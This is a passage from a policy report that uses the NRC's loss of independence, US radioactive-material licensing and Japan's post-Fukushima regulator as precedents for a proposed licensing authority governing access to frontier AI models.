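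The commissioners were also slow. Stein, who supports nuclear power, calculated that from 2019 they took an average of 270 days to vote on policies and rules their staff had sent them. Their procedures allowed 18 to 60 days, and they finished only 20% of votes on time. A vote needs three participants, so when the agency had only three commissioners, any one of them could block action by not voting. A proposed rule on cybersecurity was pending from 2017 until the NRC withdrew it in 2025.

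Many Democrats accepted part of this criticism. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, by 88 votes to 2 in the Senate. The act requires the NRC to work efficiently and not to "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. It also cut the hourly fees for companies developing advanced reactors, but left the adequate-protection standard in place.

It is less clear that the NRC caused the shortage of new reactors. Between 2012 and 2018 it licensed 14 large ones, but companies have finished only the two at Vogtle. Cheap natural gas and the difficulty of financing such expensive projects explain much of the shortfall. The NRC had even built a third office building to handle a wave of applications that never came. Its current chairman, Ho Nieh, calls the building a "memorial" to that expected boom, the Washington Examiner reports in *The man leading Trump's nuclear renaissance*.

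Regulation can also raise costs after a company has its licence, for example if officials demand design changes during construction. Some companies may never have applied because they expected a long and expensive review. The NRC may therefore still have limited reactor construction, but the 14 licences suggest that faster reviews alone would not have produced many more reactors.

The agency had also begun to speed up before it rewrote its rules. It planned to spend 27 months reviewing TerraPower's application for a construction permit and finished in 18. Judi Greenwald, who heads the pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance, credited better project management and earlier contact with applicants (POWER, 2026). The White House order came out partway through the review, so political pressure may also have helped.

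An access authority would also be tempted to refuse access too often, because wrong refusals are hard to see. Congress could tell it to count the harm done by wrong refusals, as the ADVANCE Act in effect tells the NRC to do. Going further and making the authority responsible for spreading the use of AI would be risky.

### The White House takes control

In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to the White House for review. According to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho 2026), the president decides if the NRC and the reviewers disagree. The review has sometimes slowed the agency. Commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025, but it was still at the White House in February 2026.

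Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed on May 23, 2025, requires the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on any application to keep an existing one running. If the NRC misses a deadline, it can't charge for further hours of review, but the applicant does not automatically get a licence. This is a sensible way to enforce deadlines that an access authority could also use, although an agency worried about money might rush the hardest cases. The order also calls for staff cuts and a rewrite of all the NRC's regulations within 18 months.

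Trump complained in the order that the NRC had failed at "efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy". Congress had split up the AEC so that the safety regulator would not have to promote the industry. The ADVANCE Act requires less of the NRC, only that it not hinder the industry without good reason.

On June 13, 2025, the White House sent an email dismissing Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. He was the first NRC commissioner fired by a president. ProPublica reported that he had spoken publicly about the importance of the agency's independence. The president's team did not accuse him of neglect or misconduct, but said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had long argued for lighter regulation, announced her resignation the next month. She cited family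 reasons, though people who knew her told Camacho she was also unhappy with how the administration had treated her.

Energy Department officials gained influence inside the NRC as well. One of them, a young lawyer named Seth Cohen, joined the committee steering its reform. David Wright, then the NRC's chair, told senators that Cohen had said the agency would "sort of rubber-stamp" reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments had already approved. Wright said he had objected. Someone familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Cohen had only proposed simultaneous reviews. But ProPublica obtained records of another meeting, in which Cohen told colleagues to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do".

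Between January 2025 and February 2026, 443 people left the NRC and 57 joined, according to ProPublica's count from agency reports. The agency had hired nearly 350 people in the last year of the Biden administration. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that more than 500 people had left in 2025, from a staff of about 2,800. By either count, the agency lost roughly one employee in six, including many of its most experienced experts. The White House's 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*.

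### Fewer inspections and new rules

In 2026 NRC managers proposed cutting inspectors' hours on existing plants by 40% while keeping resident inspectors, according to an internal document described by CNN's Ella Nilsen in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*.

| Type of inspection | Proposed cut in hours |
|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness | 56% |
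| Security | 48% |
| Radiation protection | 38% |
| Reactor safety | 30% |

Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the cuts by saying that these inspections now turn up few problems because companies manage them well. That may be true, but companies may also behave well because they expect inspectors. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant problems that plants had missed, but the employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident. Stephen Burns, a former chair, was open to fewer inspections if the agency checked the results carefully.

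In July the NRC proposed to replace the "as low as reasonably achievable" requirement with fixed dose thresholds. The proposal would also allow some workers' doses to be averaged over several years. On September 18, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, senior Democrats on the committees that fund the agency, wrote to Nieh about the combined effect of 27 rulemakings changing 47 regulations and of changes to 71 guidance documents. They supported efficient regulation but asked how the NRC would notice if safety got worse, and what would make it restore a rule it had dropped (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The NRC will find those questions harder to answer because it has lost so many experts.

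Several of the new rules are now final. In October the NRC finished one that lets applicants reuse test results from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. After critics objected, it added wording to say that it would still make its own safety judgement. In November it set strict deadlines for contested hearings, with three tracks based on a case's complexity. It dropped a plan to limit who could represent the public without a lawyer, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The added wording and the dropped plan suggest that public comments still had some effect.

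On November 17 the NRC published a rule that narrows the work of its advisory committee. The committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals or the agency's safety research, and it would lose the power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by December 17, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsing the change.

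The House has passed a bill that would write similar limits into law. It also passed bills that would raise some staff's pay and drop the mandatory hearing when nobody affected asks for one (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and will take over the oversight committees in January. They may question the NRC more closely, but many of them also want faster licensing.

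### Nieh's defence

Nieh, whom Trump made chair in January 2026, denies that the agency has given up its judgement. "Independence does not mean isolation," he said in June, arguing that the NRC should not cut itself off from the country's needs when demand for electricity is rising so fast (Acharya 2026). In April he had told Congress that the administration was not attacking the agency (Portuondo 2026).

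Some evidence supports Nieh. Long Mott was the third advanced reactor project to receive a construction permit in 2026, and no public evidence shows that the White House told commissioners how to vote on any of them. AI data centres need a lot of power, and supporters such as the consultant Brett Rampal think the NRC had been "frozen in time". Elected leaders of both parties also wanted it to move faster, and a regulator should listen to them about how much delay is acceptable.

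But independence matters most when an agency needs to refuse something the president wants, and there is no public sign that the NRC has yet had to do so under Nieh. Serious accidents are so rare that several years without one would not show that the new system is safe. Some of the industry's supporters are worried. Greenwald wants the NRC to keep its independence because nuclear power cannot expand without a regulator that people trust. Nearly a dozen NRC experts and industry officials told Axios (2025) that public confidence could collapse if politics seemed to outweigh expertise.

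### What the law protected

*Slaughter* probably ended the commissioners' protection from dismissal. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) treats the question as settled. The Court did not rule on the NRC's statute, but a dismissed commissioner who sued would have little chance of winning.

Much of the NRC's independence had never been required by statute. Presidents since Reagan had required other agencies to submit draft rules for review but had chosen to exempt independent commissions. They had also avoided firing commissioners, even when they might have had cause. In 2011, four commissioners complained to the White House that the chair, Gregory Jaczko, was intimidating staff. President Obama could have replaced him as chair immediately, but Jaczko stayed until he resigned the next year, under quiet pressure, according to Stein.

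| Safeguard | Basis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal only for cause | Statute | Probably unenforceable |
| No more than three commissioners from one party | Statute | Still followed |
| Adequate protection of the public | Statute | Unchanged |
| Expert advisory committee | Statute, with no minimum size | Nine members, with fewer tasks planned |
| Low-dose radiation rule | NRC regulation | Proposed for removal |
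| Draft rules free from White House review | Presidents' restraint | Ended in 2025 |
| Energy Department kept out of NRC management | Mostly custom | Ended in 2025 |

The surviving legal duties still matter because opponents could ask a court to enforce the adequate-protection standard if the NRC licensed an unsafe reactor under pressure. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. But they still tend to defer to agencies on technical questions, and they can act only after the agency has made its decision. Reactor owners must also carry private insurance, and insurers could charge careless companies more.

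The advisory committee's role and size depend on the details of its statute. Stein believed the law required the committee to review licence renewals, but the NRC now reads the law differently. The 1957 statute also capped membership at 15 but set no minimum, so a president could shrink the committee without asking Congress. A charter for an AI access authority could set a minimum number of expert advisers, list the decisions they must review, and require the authority to publish their advice before it acts. It could also bar officials whose job is to promote American AI from taking part in decisions about individual applicants. These rules would not keep experienced staff from leaving, and the authority would need those staff to judge whether a model or its user was safe.

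## Licences to hold radioactive material

The NRC helps decide who may hold the radioactive sources that hospitals, universities and companies use. Doctors treat cancer with them, engineers look for cracks in pipeline welds, and drilling firms lower them into wells to study the rock. If misused, some of the same material could kill people or contaminate part of a city. Banning it would do great harm, so regulators certify the users. This system is a closer precedent for access to AI models than the NRC's reactor licensing, because it covers thousands of ordinary organisations.

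The NRC's *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses* (2026) lists 16,740 licences issued to named holders as of March. About 7,800 were industrial, 7,500 medical and 700 academic.

### Five categories of hazard

The International Atomic Energy Agency sorts quantities of radioactive material into five categories according to what would happen to someone who removed a source from its shielding and held it or stayed close to it (NRC, *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*).

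| Category | Likely harm to someone close to the unshielded source |
|---|---|
| 1 | Permanent injury after a few minutes, possible death within an hour |
| 2 | Possible permanent injury after minutes to hours, possible death within hours to days |
| 3 | Possible permanent injury after several hours, death unlikely |
| 4 and 5 | Permanent injury unlikely |

The category depends on the material as well as the amount. Regulators measure the amount in becquerels, and one becquerel is one atom decaying each second. Cobalt-60 reaches category 2 at 0.3 terabecquerels (trillion becquerels) and category 1 at 30. For caesium-137, the thresholds are 1 and 100 terabecquerels.

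An organisation that keeps several sources behind the same barrier must divide each amount by its category 2 threshold and add the results. A total of 1 or more counts as category 2, where the NRC's stricter security rules begin. A laboratory with 0.2 terabecquerels of cobalt-60 and 0.5 of caesium-137 has a total of 0.2/0.3 + 0.5/1, or about 1.17, so it falls under those rules.

The categories are based only on radiation's effects on the body. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, thinks this is too narrow. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019) recommended that the NRC also consider deaths during evacuations and economic losses, and tighten security for some smaller quantities. The NRC generally disagreed, saying GAO's evidence was insufficient. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) warns that an attack with a category 3 quantity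 could cause billions of dollars of damage. The NRC told The Washington Times (2024) that it still looks mainly at prompt deaths and radiation injuries.

The NRC's measure suits accidents better than attacks, which might do most of their damage through panic and disruption. If Congress graded AI models by hazard, it would also have to specify in the statute which harms count. A model that finds software flaws, for example, might never directly kill anyone but could help someone shut down a payment system.

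### Who issues the licences

Officials issue a specific licence to a named organisation after examining its application. A general licence is part of the regulations, so anyone who meets its terms can use the equipment it covers without applying, though users of some devices must register. General licences cover low-risk equipment such as certain industrial gauges. Householders do not need a licence for a smoke detector.

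In most of the country a state agency issues the specific licences. The NRC can transfer this work to a state if it finds that the state's programme adequately protects the public and is compatible with the NRC's own. The NRC then reviews the programme periodically. In September 2026 Indiana became the 41st such "agreement state" and took over 213 licences, according to WBAA's *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* (2026). Indiana's governor expects faster permits and lower fees. But Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told WBAA that Indiana could not set stricter limits to protect workers if the NRC loosened its radiation rules.

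### What a hospital has to show

A hospital that wants a machine containing 200 terabecquerels of cobalt-60 to treat brain tumours needs a specific licence, because this amount is far above the category 1 threshold. If the regulator does not already know the hospital, officials must visit it before deciding whether to grant the licence. They ask about its business, building, radiation safety and staff qualifications, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016). For a source this strong, they also review the hospital's security measures.

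The hospital must then meet federal security rules before the source arrives. *Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2 Quantities of Radioactive Material* (eCFR, 2013) sets out these rules. The hospital names a reviewing official, certifies under oath that this person is trustworthy, and lets the official decide which staff may be alone with the source. Only people whose jobs require this access are eligible. The official checks each person's identity, education and past seven years of employment, and speaks to references, including, if possible, some the person did not suggest. The NRC sends the person's fingerprints to the FBI for a criminal-record check.

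The hospital cannot refuse a staff member access solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal. It must explain any refusal, give the person a chance to correct mistakes, and review the decision if asked. When someone no longer needs access, the hospital must take them off its list within seven working days.

The hospital must keep the source in a secure area and be able to immediately detect any attempt to remove it. It must coordinate its plans with the local police every year and report an attempted theft to the NRC within four hours of discovering it. Before shipping the source, the seller must confirm with the regulator, or through the NRC's verification system, that the hospital's licence covers that material in that amount at that address. A national database tracks category 1 and 2 sources, and inspectors can examine the source and the hospital's records.

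Theft and bad judgement remain risks under these rules. In a report on industrial users, GAO found that companies struggled to decide which employees to trust. It also counted four thefts between 2006 and 2012 of radiography cameras, portable devices used to inspect welds.

### What a road builder has to show

A road builder that wants a portable gauge to measure soil density has much less to prove. Because the gauge's radioactive source is weak, the company does not have to fingerprint its staff or coordinate with the police. It still needs a specific licence, so it has to write an application and answer officials' questions, even though most licences for these gauges contain the same conditions.

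In May the NRC (2026) proposed a simpler way to authorise portable gauges and some other low-risk uses. A company would register, pay a fee and certify that it understood the rules. Inspections would continue, and the company could not accumulate enough material to trigger the stricter security rules. A regulator can learn little from a registration form about whether a company is genuine, so the simpler process makes sense only for weak sources.

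The NRC also wants to loosen the rules for strong sources. Employers must currently repeat the fingerprint and criminal-record checks every ten years. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) would drop the repeat checks, because none since 2013 has led an employer to withdraw someone's access. This is some evidence that the repeat checks find little, but most people will have had only one.

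The proposal would also end weekly checks that category 2 sources are still in place. The NRC argues that crews handle many of these sources daily and would notice a loss. This argument is less convincing for sources that people seldom use. The NRC plans to publish the final rule on March 31, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

### Three undercover tests

GAO has tested the licensing system undercover three times. In the first test, investigators checked whether the NRC had fixed weaknesses that GAO reported in 2003. They obtained a licence for a fictitious company, and sellers agreed to supply what GAO considered a dangerous quantity of material. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) recommended regular oversight of the officials who examine applications, protection against counterfeit licences, and better screening of applicants, perhaps with compulsory visits.

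The NRC suspended licensing on June 1, 2007, as soon as it learned of the test. Eleven days later it told officials to generally visit or meet new applicants before issuing a licence. GAO eventually marked all three recommendations as carried out. But the NRC (2007) disputed the danger and compared the radiation from a bomb made with the material to that of a CAT scan.

The second test, published in 2016, assessed the new screening. Investigators applied for three licences in the names of fictitious companies, one from the NRC and two from agreement states. Officials' visits stopped two applications, but the third succeeded, and sellers again agreed to supply a dangerous quantity. The NRC wrote to all 37 agreement states of the time and gave officials more training on visits. In 2019 it updated its guidance to require officials to visit every unknown applicant and ask about security, which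 satisfied one of GAO's three recommendations.

The other two recommendations were to add category 3 sources to the national databases and to make sellers confirm category 3 licences with the regulator. The NRC's staff advised against both in 2017. In 2021 the agency decided to pursue a rule on confirming licences, but it still has no plans to track category 3 sources nationally.

In the third test, published in 2022, GAO checked whether the system would stop someone from buying material with a fraudulent licence. Investigators bought category 3 quantities from two American sellers but refused delivery, and the material was returned safely. A third order failed because the fraud was discovered. GAO urged the NRC to immediately require sellers to verify category 3 licences, and to make licences harder to forge, perhaps by replacing paper ones with electronic ones.

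In March 2024 the NRC's commissioners split 2–2 on the draft rule for sellers, with one of their five seats vacant, and the rule did not advance. The NRC also postponed its work on more secure licences and now expects to finish it in early 2027. In March 2026 GAO still listed both recommendations as open.

The three small tests show that a certificate is reliable only if the issuer checks the applicant's identity and the seller has to confirm that the certificate is valid, though they cannot show how often a dishonest applicant would succeed. The 2019 guidance strengthened the identity check, but that helps little if a seller accepts a forged licence. Regulators also have to inspect licence holders later, because a genuine applicant can become careless or go out of business.

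An AI access authority would need similar tests, but its managers would have little reason to commission tests that might embarrass them. Congress could have an outside body such as GAO run the tests every year, and could set a deadline for the authority to publicly accept or reject each recommendation. GAO had waited almost eight years for the rule on sellers when the commissioners deadlocked.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

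Frontier models, like radioactive sources, have many legitimate users, and their risks vary widely. An AI authority could use something like a general licence for capabilities that could do little harm, which would leave its examiners more time for models such as Mythos 5. It could also let employers vet their own staff, under rules about what to check and how an employee can challenge a refusal.

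Delegation to states would work less well for AI models than for radioactive material. An organisation must keep a radioactive source somewhere, and the regulator there decides on the licence. But a software company could set up an office in the most lenient state and use the model from anywhere.

AI models would also be harder to grade than radioactive sources. Radioactivity is measured in a standard unit, the becquerel, so a hospital can calculate the category of its sources. Scores on AI tests are a much rougher guide to danger, and they can become outdated when users find new ways to combine a model with other tools.

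Regulators can count and locate radioactive sources, although they did not always do so. In 2003 GAO found that nobody knew how many sealed sources there were in the United States, because regulators tracked licence holders instead. It counted more than 1,300 incidents since 1998 in which sources had been lost, stolen or abandoned, though most of the lost devices were later found. The NRC says that it and the states now oversee about 80,000 category 1 and 2 quantities of radioactive material.

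Access to a hosted AI model can't be counted like a physical object, but the developer has more control than a seller of cobalt. The seller confirms a licence once, before shipping, while a developer could check a customer's certificate at every login, record what the customer does and cut off access immediately. The developer can also make a stolen password useless by cancelling it, whereas stolen cobalt-60 stays dangerous for years. It would therefore be safer for an AI authority to give trial access to applicants it is unsure about than for the NRC to do the same.

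These controls have limits. Cutting off a customer does not delete attack code that the model has already written. Records help only if someone reads them. A hospital may also not want a developer to keep a list of the weaknesses in its network. Developers earn money from the customers they would be watching, so Congress would need to require them to check certificates and review records, with penalties for failing to do so, and let the authority's inspectors sample the records.

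Controls modelled on these licences would not work for a model whose weights are public or stolen. The owner of a radioactive source can notice when it is stolen, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. The authority could not count or recall the copies, and people could run them without a certificate.

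## Japan's nuclear regulator before and after Fukushima

Until 2012 Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, parliament replaced the agency with a commission, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). Both regulators oversaw the same companies and many of the same reactors, so Japan offers an unusually direct comparison. The NRA has been much stricter than its predecessor. But in 2023 it agreed to let the ministry decide how long reactors may run, and for years it failed to notice that one company was giving it misleading earthquake data.

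### A safety agency inside the industry ministry

The old regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Officials could move between safety work and promoting nuclear power, and some could hope to retire to a job at a power company. Over 50 years, 68 former elite METI officials took top positions at electricity suppliers, according to The Japan Times' *Utilities got 68 ex-bureaucrats via amakudari* (2011). Five of them went to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi.

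On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators. Operators could not keep the fuel cool, and three reactors melted down. The government ordered about 146,500 people to leave their homes. Sixty hospital and nursing-home patients died that month from complications of the evacuation.

Parliament appointed a ten-member commission, NAIIC, which had the power to demand documents and interviewed 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

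### What NISA and TEPCO knew

The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known of several dangers for years, including earthquakes. Engineers in the 1960s had designed the plant's oldest reactors for shaking of 265 gal (a gal is a unit of acceleration, and gravity is about 980 gal). After stricter guidelines appeared in 2006, NISA told companies to recheck their plants. In an interim report on one reactor, TEPCO assumed shaking of 600 gal and declared the reactor safe. NISA accepted the report in 2009, although it covered only the reactor building and seven of the many important pieces of equipment.

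The full check was due in June 2009, but TEPCO decided internally to finish it in January 2016. TEPCO already knew that many parts needed strengthening. It had strengthened nothing in reactors 1 to 3 when the earthquake struck, and NISA had not required it to move faster.

NISA and TEPCO had also known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power there. NISA gave TEPCO no specific instructions. It published nothing about the problem and kept no records, so outsiders had no chance to object.

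NISA told companies they did not need to consider a long power failure because the probability was small, then asked them to write the justification. The commission had to use its legal powers to get evidence of this. NISA also failed to pass on safety measures that the United States had ordered after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident.

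TEPCO feared that new rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. The regulators had assured the public that nuclear plants were safe, so they were reluctant to demand improvements that might suggest otherwise.

This is strong evidence of capture, but it does not show that NISA's place inside METI was its main cause. The commission also blamed a lack of expertise. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed Japanese habits such as a "reluctance to question authority" and thought other Japanese people in the same jobs might have done no better. If he was right, moving the same officials to a new agency would have changed little. The NRC kept many of its predecessor's habits after the US separated nuclear regulation from promotion in 1974.

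### How parliament designed the new regulator

The NRA opened in September 2012 as an external body of the Environment Ministry. Its founding act makes it a commission with its own legal authority, requires its members to use that authority independently, and lets it issue its own regulations (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012).

The prime minister appoints the chair and four other commissioners for five-year terms, with the consent of both houses of parliament. The act excludes current employees of nuclear companies. The government also barred anyone who had worked for one in the previous three years, according to Eco-Business' *Rules for selecting members of new nuclear regulatory organization decided*.

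The NRA's commissioners have stronger protection from dismissal than their American counterparts ever had. The prime minister must remove a commissioner who goes bankrupt, receives a prison sentence or takes a job with a nuclear company. The prime minister can dismiss one for incapacity or misconduct only after hearing the NRA's opinion and getting the consent of both houses of the Diet. Congress could not copy this consent requirement for an AI access authority, because the US Supreme Court rejected a similar requirement for the Senate's consent in *Myers*.

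Parliament also tried to stop Nuclear Regulation Authority staff from making decisions with a future job at METI in mind. The act's supplementary provisions bar staff from transferring to government bodies that promote nuclear energy, but for the first five years the government could make exceptions on "unavoidable grounds". Sekine reported in *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency* that the rule would at first cover only seven senior officials out of 485 staff.

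This "no-return" rule does not stop the NRA from taking staff from METI or the industry. The anti-nuclear group CNIC complains that the NRA borrows staff from companies it regulates and assigns them to licensing work. The NRA needs people who understand reactors, and most of them have worked for a nuclear company or a ministry that promotes nuclear power.

The act requires the NRA to disclose its information thoroughly, and the commissioners normally meet in public. In January 2013, however, a senior official gave a company a draft report on geological faults under its plant about a week before publication. The NRA removed him, The Japan Times reported in *Senior NRA official axed over data leak* (2013). It then banned staff from meeting plant operators alone, even for courtesy visits, according to The Japan Times' *NRA to boost transparency after nuke industry contacts* (2013).

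The reforms of 2012 also let the NRA apply new safety standards to old reactors, a practice called backfitting. NISA had mostly left such improvements to the companies. Every reactor had to meet the standards the NRA introduced in 2013 before it could restart. In 2019 the NRA refused to extend a deadline for building facilities to protect against terrorist attacks, so Kyushu Electric had to shut down Sendai 1, which was running, the next year. NISA, by contrast, had let TEPCO put off its earthquake check for years.

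### Approvals, a refusal and long delays

Japan had 54 reactors before the accident and none running 14 months after it. By September 2026, 15 had resumed operation and 17 were at some stage of review, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Only 11 were operating at the time and more than 20 were being dismantled, according to NRA figures in Business Day's *Chubu Electric president and chair resign over falsified quake‑safety data* (2026).

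On November 13, 2024, the NRA refused a restart application under the new standards for the first time, for reactor 2 at the Tsuruga plant. The standards forbid important buildings above an active fault, and NRA experts had concluded in 2013 and again in 2015 that such a fault ran under the reactor. Its owner, Japan Atomic Power, disagreed and applied to restart it in November 2015. The review team decided that the possibility of an active fault beneath the building "cannot be denied", according to World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules* (2024).

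The NRA required Japan Atomic Power to show that the ground would not move, and the company could not do so. Putting the burden of proof on the company makes sense for a reactor, since an earthquake might destroy the building and the company could not move it. Japan Atomic Power said it was disappointed and would work towards applying again.

The decision took nine years, partly because problems with the company's documents led to a two-year suspension of the review (S&P Global, 2024). Kamisawa, in *Denial of Approval to Restart due to Active Fault*, called the judgement sound but thought the NRA could have ended the review earlier. He also blamed earlier regulators for overlooking a large, well-documented fault only 250 metres from the reactor.

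The nuclear industry thinks Japan kept its reactors idle for far too long. A headline listed in JAIF's *Japan’s Electricity Supply-and-Demand Balance to See Reserve Margin of Three Percent* reports a complaint from an energy symposium that suspending plants for 12 years was "unacceptable". While the reactors were idle, Japan burned more imported fossil fuel, which cost money and polluted the air.

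The NRA was only one cause of the delays. Courts stopped some reactors that it had approved, and companies usually waited for local governments to agree. The NRA could also be fairly quick. Sendai 1 restarted in August 2015, about two years after Kyushu Electric applied. The NRA later held review meetings more often to speed up its work, according to one of its annual reports. But nine years is still too long to leave a company without an answer, especially when the NRA's own experts had identified the decisive problem before the company applied.

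### Who decides how long a reactor may run

After the accident, Japanese law limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised energy prices, and the government wanted to run old reactors for longer. In February 2023 the cabinet adopted a plan to maximize the use of nuclear power. Three days later, although the NRA's commissioners normally decide by consensus, they voted 4–1 for a matching change in their rules. Many of the 1,749 public comments opposed the change, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

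Akira Ishiwatari, the geologist who dissented, said that the change neither improved safety nor rested on new scientific or technical findings. Another commissioner, Tomoyuki Sugiyama, voted for it but complained that government pressure had "rushed" the discussion. Claims Journal (2023) reported that the chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, denied giving in to pressure.

Parliament passed the new law that May. The 60-year limit moved into the Electricity Business Act, under which METI's minister approves extensions. Companies can exclude from the 60 years any time a reactor was idle for reasons beyond their control, as METI's *Promulgation of Ministerial Ordinance Partially Revising the Regulations for Enforcement* (2025) explains. For example, a reactor that started in 1985 could run until 2057 instead of 2045 if METI agreed to exclude 12 years of shutdown. The NRA must examine each reactor after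 30 years and at least every ten years after that, and can refuse to let it continue. The new system took full effect in June 2025.

JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, says the move makes clear that the limit was always a matter of energy policy, not safety. This argument is reasonable, because a reactor does not suddenly become dangerous when it turns 60, and regular inspections are a better guide to its condition than its age. Elected ministers can also fairly decide how much nuclear power the country should use, much as British ministers set the inflation target.

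The way the NRA agreed to the change is harder to defend. Its staff had discussed reactor lifetimes with METI's energy agency in closed-door meetings, which officials had to explain to reporters in December 2022, according to RNA News' *Credible nuclear regulation needs independence, transparency* (2023). When the NRA released documents about these contacts, it blacked out passages and withheld energy agency material, according to RNA News' *“Confusion to the public” and “embarrassing expressions”* (2023). The parliamentary commission had recommended publishing minutes of the regulator's meetings with both companies and agencies that promote nuclear power, but the NRA's 2013 ban on private meetings covered only the companies.

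### The earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant stands on the coast about 200 km west of Tokyo, in an area where scientists expect a very large earthquake. The company applied to restart reactor 4 in 2014 and reactor 3 in 2015. Before restarting them, it had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience. The NRA accepted its estimate of 1,200 gal in September 2023.

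Chubu had told the NRA that it simulated 20 sets of seismic waves and used the one closest to their average. In fact, employees first picked the wave they wanted and then chose 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). For example, if simulations of one earthquake averaged 1,000 gal but the company wanted to use 900, it could keep running the simulation, discard most of the stronger results and submit 20 that averaged 900. Each wave would come from a real calculation, so a reviewer who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong.

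A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. The records for the other 17 were too incomplete to judge, according to 张 (2026), in *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*. Senior managers had dismissed concerns that whistleblowers raised within the company in 2019 and 2021. In February 2025 a whistleblower told the NRA. Its staff interviewed the whistleblower and questioned Chubu, which admitted the misconduct in December, according to *Japan’s Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (The Japan News, 2026). The NRA suspended the review that month, and Yamanaka announced in January 2026 that the agency would scrap the work done so far.

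Chubu's president and chairman resigned in September, and the company withdrew its applications. In November METI ordered it to improve its operations, according to The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations*. On December 1 Japanese media reported that the NRA's staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories. The NRA was expected to punish the company by the end of the year.

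The NRA acted firmly once it received the tip, even though the government wanted more reactors running. But it had spent more than nine years reviewing the application and had approved the estimate without discovering the manipulation.

The lawyers found that managers had harshly reprimanded staff over the slow review, which added to the pressure to cheat. Faster reviews might have reduced that pressure but probably would not have prevented the fraud, because it began by about 2012, before Chubu applied.

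### The international rule on separation

Long before the accident, Japan had promised to keep nuclear regulation separate from promotion. Article 8 of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each member country to give its regulator enough authority, expertise and money, and to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The treaty does not require the two to belong to different ministries, so Japan could argue that NISA complied.

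Member countries check compliance mainly by questioning one another. Every three years, each country submits a report, answers written questions from the others and discusses its record at a meeting in Vienna. Nobody can fine a country that does badly. A government can also invite the International Atomic Energy Agency to send a team of senior regulators from other countries. The team compares the host's laws and practices with the agency's standards, interviews officials, watches inspections and makes recommendations. A follow-up team usually visits a few years later to check progress.

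Such a team visited Japan in 2007 and concluded that NISA was effectively independent of METI's energy agency. It suggested only that the law could make this clearer. Five years later the parliamentary commission called the regulators' independence "a mockery". The team had relied largely on documents and interviews that Japanese officials provided, whereas the commission could demand documents that NISA did not want to hand over.

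Peer review worked better in 2016, when a team of foreign experts praised the NRA's independence and openness but found its inspections too rigid. Parliament changed the law the next year, and a more flexible inspection system began in 2020. Foreign reviews seem more likely to improve a regulator that wants advice than to uncover problems a regulator is hiding.

### How much the new design explains

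The NRA has clearly been stricter than NISA, but the accident changed more than the regulator's legal status. It also frightened voters, ruined TEPCO's reputation and brought in new safety standards. NISA might also have become stricter after three meltdowns, even if it had stayed inside METI. The NRA's job was also easier in one respect, because most reactors were already shut when it began work. Refusing to restart an idle reactor takes less courage than closing one that supplies a city, though the NRA in effect closed operating reactors at Sendai.

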